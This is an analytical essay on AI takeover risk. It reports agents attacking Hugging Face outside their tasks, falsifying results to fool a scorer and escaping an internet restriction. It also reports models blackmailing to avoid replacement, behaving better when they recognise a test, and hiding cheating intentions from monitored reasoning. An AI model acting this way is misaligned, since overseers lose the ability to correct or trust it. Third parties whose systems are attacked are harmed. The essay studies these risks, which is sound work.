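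The transcripts contradict the last part. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and at least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Nobody had told any of them to attack Hugging Face. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. A reader's comment on the post offers a better version of the sceptical reading. It suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. This is probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because it is almost exactly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

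Other evidence supports the sceptics better. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6 per cent ever used the message board. Most of the attackers ran on a single internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and Greenblatt attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Training therefore seems to make a large difference, and developers could train models to be less persistent, although customers who want long projects finished will push developers to make them more so.

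#### A rate from the AI Security Institute

How often agents step outside their instructions can't be judged from one dramatic incident. In 122 runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 runs (about 8 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 runs, and this clustering is more interesting than their rate. If they had fallen at random, they would have occurred in about 18 different runs. One unsanctioned action may make another more likely, as premise 2 suggests, or a few runs may have given the agent more opportunities. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of the order of events in each run might.

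Some of the behaviour the institute has found is also of a more worrying kind than July's. Greenblatt says the agents that attacked Hugging Face only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But Egan reports that the institute disclosed in August that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

### What the overseer can still see

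METR could say something about the agents' motives because these models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Reading every transcript themselves in eight-hour days would have left them less than seven minutes for each, and each was extremely long. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". So even when studying a failure of oversight afterwards, without having to respond in real time, the investigators depended on AI to learn what had happened.

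Agents had also falsified the apparent result of some action in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was small and, according to Greenblatt, easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a person reading those transcripts would have seen the same false entries.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to overseers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This is one company's finding about one model, and it doesn't show that monitoring is impossible. But it is what we would expect from premise 3, and it deprives overseers of some of the information they most need.

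#### Machines that recognise a test

A machine with evaluation awareness, meaning that it knows it is being tested, can behave well until the test is over. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models control of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in up to 96 per cent of runs, in a scenario that deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, the model first had to consider whether the situation was real. It tried to blackmail him in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

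Claude reached these conclusions itself, so the comparison doesn't prove that they caused the difference. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), came closer to showing a cause. The researchers trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to remove that recognition, covert actions became more common again.

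Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, and some of it came from better recognition of tests, but nobody knows how much of each. The same doubt applies to every reassuring test result in this field, and it will grow if more capable models become better at telling tests from ordinary work.

### Corrections that worked

People have nevertheless stopped misbehaving machines several times, and no machine is known to have prevented them. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its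 riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

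The shelving is the most reassuring of these examples. A test caught the fault before customers had the model, and the company gave up a product in a competitive market, which is evidence against the view that competition always defeats caution. The summer pauses are less reassuring because the companies acted only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The September breach also came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large training run, and OpenAI disclosed six further incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that month, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

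The system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This is the company's own judgement of a product it sells. It may well be correct, since a model can have many faults and still be too weak or too well guarded to do great harm. But the rating covers only one model at present, and a low risk repeated with each new model can add up.

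#### Does retraining remove the fault?

A pause only gives developers time to correct a machine, and a correction can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After strong training of this kind, the model stopped writing down the intention but kept cheating. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the cheating had stopped.

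*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, tested whether one fault leads to others. After the experimenters let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained, and in 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code meant to help detect such cheating. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is about as close as any experiment has come to showing a small fault grow and a correction hide what is left of it.

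The study also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. It seems that the model had been learning to see itself as a system that breaks rules, and that the instruction prevented this. So r can be above 1 under one training method and below 1 under another that differs by a few sentences. This is a fair reason for optimism, although developers had to know about the cheating before they could add the instruction.

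### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano drew on much of this evidence in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as one person facing the American military. His estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of a takeover assumes that AI is built in the fastest and easiest way. He said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports any particular number.

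He argues that when developers reward high scores in training, they get machines that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the machines to cheat more cleverly, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

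The rest of the argument concerns speed. AI companies are using AI to do their research, so each improvement could hasten the next. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. AI systems could complete less than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier, and about 40 per cent by November. In an interview later that month, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

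Christiano thinks slowing down later will be harder than it sounds. If a company holds back a new model because it is dangerous, the model may be stolen, and the company would then face a rival less able to handle it safely. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments would detect trouble early enough. This is an example of premise 3, with institutions as the slow overseer. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports his prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be so hard for people to follow that they will need AI to review AI.

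#### How firm are the numbers?

Christiano's estimates are roughly consistent. In the interview he put the risk of losing control over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving in that year and accounts for nearly all of the danger, a 10 per cent risk implies about a 30 per cent chance that people would lose control if it arrives. At full speed that chance would be higher, not far from one in two.

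But the estimates also change quickly. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae. He may have meant a slightly different event, and he had seen new evidence since. Even so, a figure that more than doubles in two months is a poor basis for planning, though it does suggest that someone who follows the field closely has become much more worried.

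The step from cheating on a test to seizing power is the weakest in his argument. The harms so far have been "very small-scale", as he told BetaKit in October. The July agents were trying to get a pass mark, and an agent that gets one may then have no reason to seek power. The thezvi newsletter, which largely agrees with Christiano, lists this among the ways such an episode could end well. A machine might also reject the plan because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. One crux, according to the newsletter, is whether an incident involving a much more capable model could escalate beyond recovery.

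The balanced-pencil argument does not depend on machines wanting power. If machines cheated and hid it better after every correction, they would still escape their overseers' control in a meaningful sense.

### Huang and the critics

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects forecasts of this kind. His main target has been Hinton, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called the track record of AI's doomsayers "horrible". One of his examples was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which he said had proved wrong (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

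Huang is right that nobody has derived the figure. Hinton agrees, and called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. He uses them to convey that the risk is serious. He told The Guardian, in remarks that Common Dreams quotes, that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that with AI "you don't get a second chance". Huang also offered no calculation when he told CBS News that there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030.

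Hinton's bad forecast about radiologists should slightly lower confidence in his other forecasts. But it concerned how soon AI would outperform radiologists, which has little to do with whether people can control a superintelligence. Doubters of AI progress have also made many bad predictions, and Christiano says his own most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress than occurred.

Both sides also have financial interests in the debate, though these don't settle who is right. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton said that Huang has a large financial stake in continued progress because he wants to sell more chips. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though it thought that leaving the analysis there would be cynical.

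Huang treats the July attack as two engineering problems. In his view, testers have to isolate agents properly, and developers have to tell software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. If laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, he told Klein, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors and expects companies to spend far more on checking. He said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification, while most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into capability.

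This position is closer to the pencil argument than it sounds. Aguirre and Miotti think nobody can contain a superintelligence. If they are right, Huang's own rule would close the laboratories that try to build one. Huang disagrees with them about whether containment is possible, which is a factual question. His experience with chip design may have made him too hopeful, because a chip can be checked against a written specification and nobody has written one for "does not harm people". His advice not to ship an unready product would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents attacked during a test. Product liability, which he thinks sufficient, works only if courts and victims can still use it afterwards.

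#### "Misguided panic"

The July 2026 essay in Persuasion against panic about superintelligence rejects the assumptions that intelligence is an objective quantity on which machines and people can be compared, that machines can improve themselves without limit, and that they will spontaneously form their own goals.

The point that no single scale ranks intelligence is fair but doesn't affect the argument much, because an overseer could still lose control to a machine that was better at planning, hacking and persuasion. The essay compares self-improvement to the long history of programs that translate or improve other programs, and says that nearly all real processes level off, which is probably true of AI too. But levelling off helps the overseer only if it happens before the machine is too far ahead, and the essay doesn't indicate at what point it will happen.

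July's evidence partly supports what the essay says about goals. The agents pursued the goal they had, a passing score, rather than inventing a new one, but they used means nobody had authorised and formed smaller goals along the way. The pencil argument needs no more than that, so showing that AI systems don't form goals spontaneously refutes only the version of the argument seen in films.

The essay's most testable claim is that AI has become easier to understand, because anyone can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. METR's investigation shows how valuable this transparency is, but developers could lose it. The model that Baker and colleagues penalised learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, and two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

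### Measurements that would separate the two sides

Much of this dispute depends on quantities people could measure before anyone builds a superintelligence. The table lists four of them, with the result each side should expect.

| Measurement | Supports the pencil argument | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults that overseers find as the capability gap widens | It falls, even with better tools | It holds steady or rises |
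| Other faults after developers correct one | They persist in tests that played no part in the correction | They shrink in those tests too |
| Time from a departure to its discovery | It exceeds the time in which departures grow severalfold | It is well below one growth time |
| Corrections that successive models need on the same tasks | Each model needs more | Each model needs fewer |

Experimenters can measure detection by planting known faults in a strong system's work and counting how many a weaker overseer finds. Engels and colleagues did something similar with games. How quickly the detection rate falls as the capability gap widens matters more than the rate at any single gap. An overseer who finds 95 per cent of faults at a small gap and 94 per cent at one twice as wide is in a good position, while one who drops from 95 to 80 per cent is not. Planted faults may be easier to find than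 natural ones, so experimenters should occasionally check the results against faults found in real use.

It is harder to find out whether a correction removes faults or hides them, because nobody has a list of the hidden ones. Developers can keep some tests out of the correction and see whether the model improves on those too. They can also estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the faults that the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five unseen. If both teams tend to miss the same kinds of fault, the true number is higher.

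According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish whether a company's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes of the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The time to discovery matters mainly relative to the speed of growth. In July, discovery took nine days while growth happened within hours, which strongly supports the pencil argument, though a single case could be bad luck. If the delay shrank to minutes in later incidents because automatic monitors caught the first few agents to use such a board, the critics could reasonably claim that engineers had learned to catch these incidents early. An absence of reports would be hard to interpret, since a company that reports no departures may have none or may have stopped finding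 them.

Comparing successive models would come closest to measuring r. Testers would give each model the same tasks, judge it by the same standard, and count how often someone had to step in. To tell a true failure rate of 8 per cent from one of 6 per cent with reasonable confidence, they would need about 2,500 runs of each model, around twenty times as many as the AI Security Institute's 122. They would also need to watch for evaluation awareness, because a model that had merely become better at spotting tests would appear to need less correction.

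If all four measures improved steadily over several generations of models, even as the gap widened, that would be strong evidence against premise 2 and would weaken premise 3. It would not apply to machines far beyond any that people had tested, which is where MIRI would say the danger begins. A decline on all four measures would be harder to dismiss, because the problem would have appeared while people still had most of the advantages.

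Outsiders can't yet take most of these measurements, because the companies hold the data. Christiano said in Toronto that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic studying private records of how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. He said they reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results.
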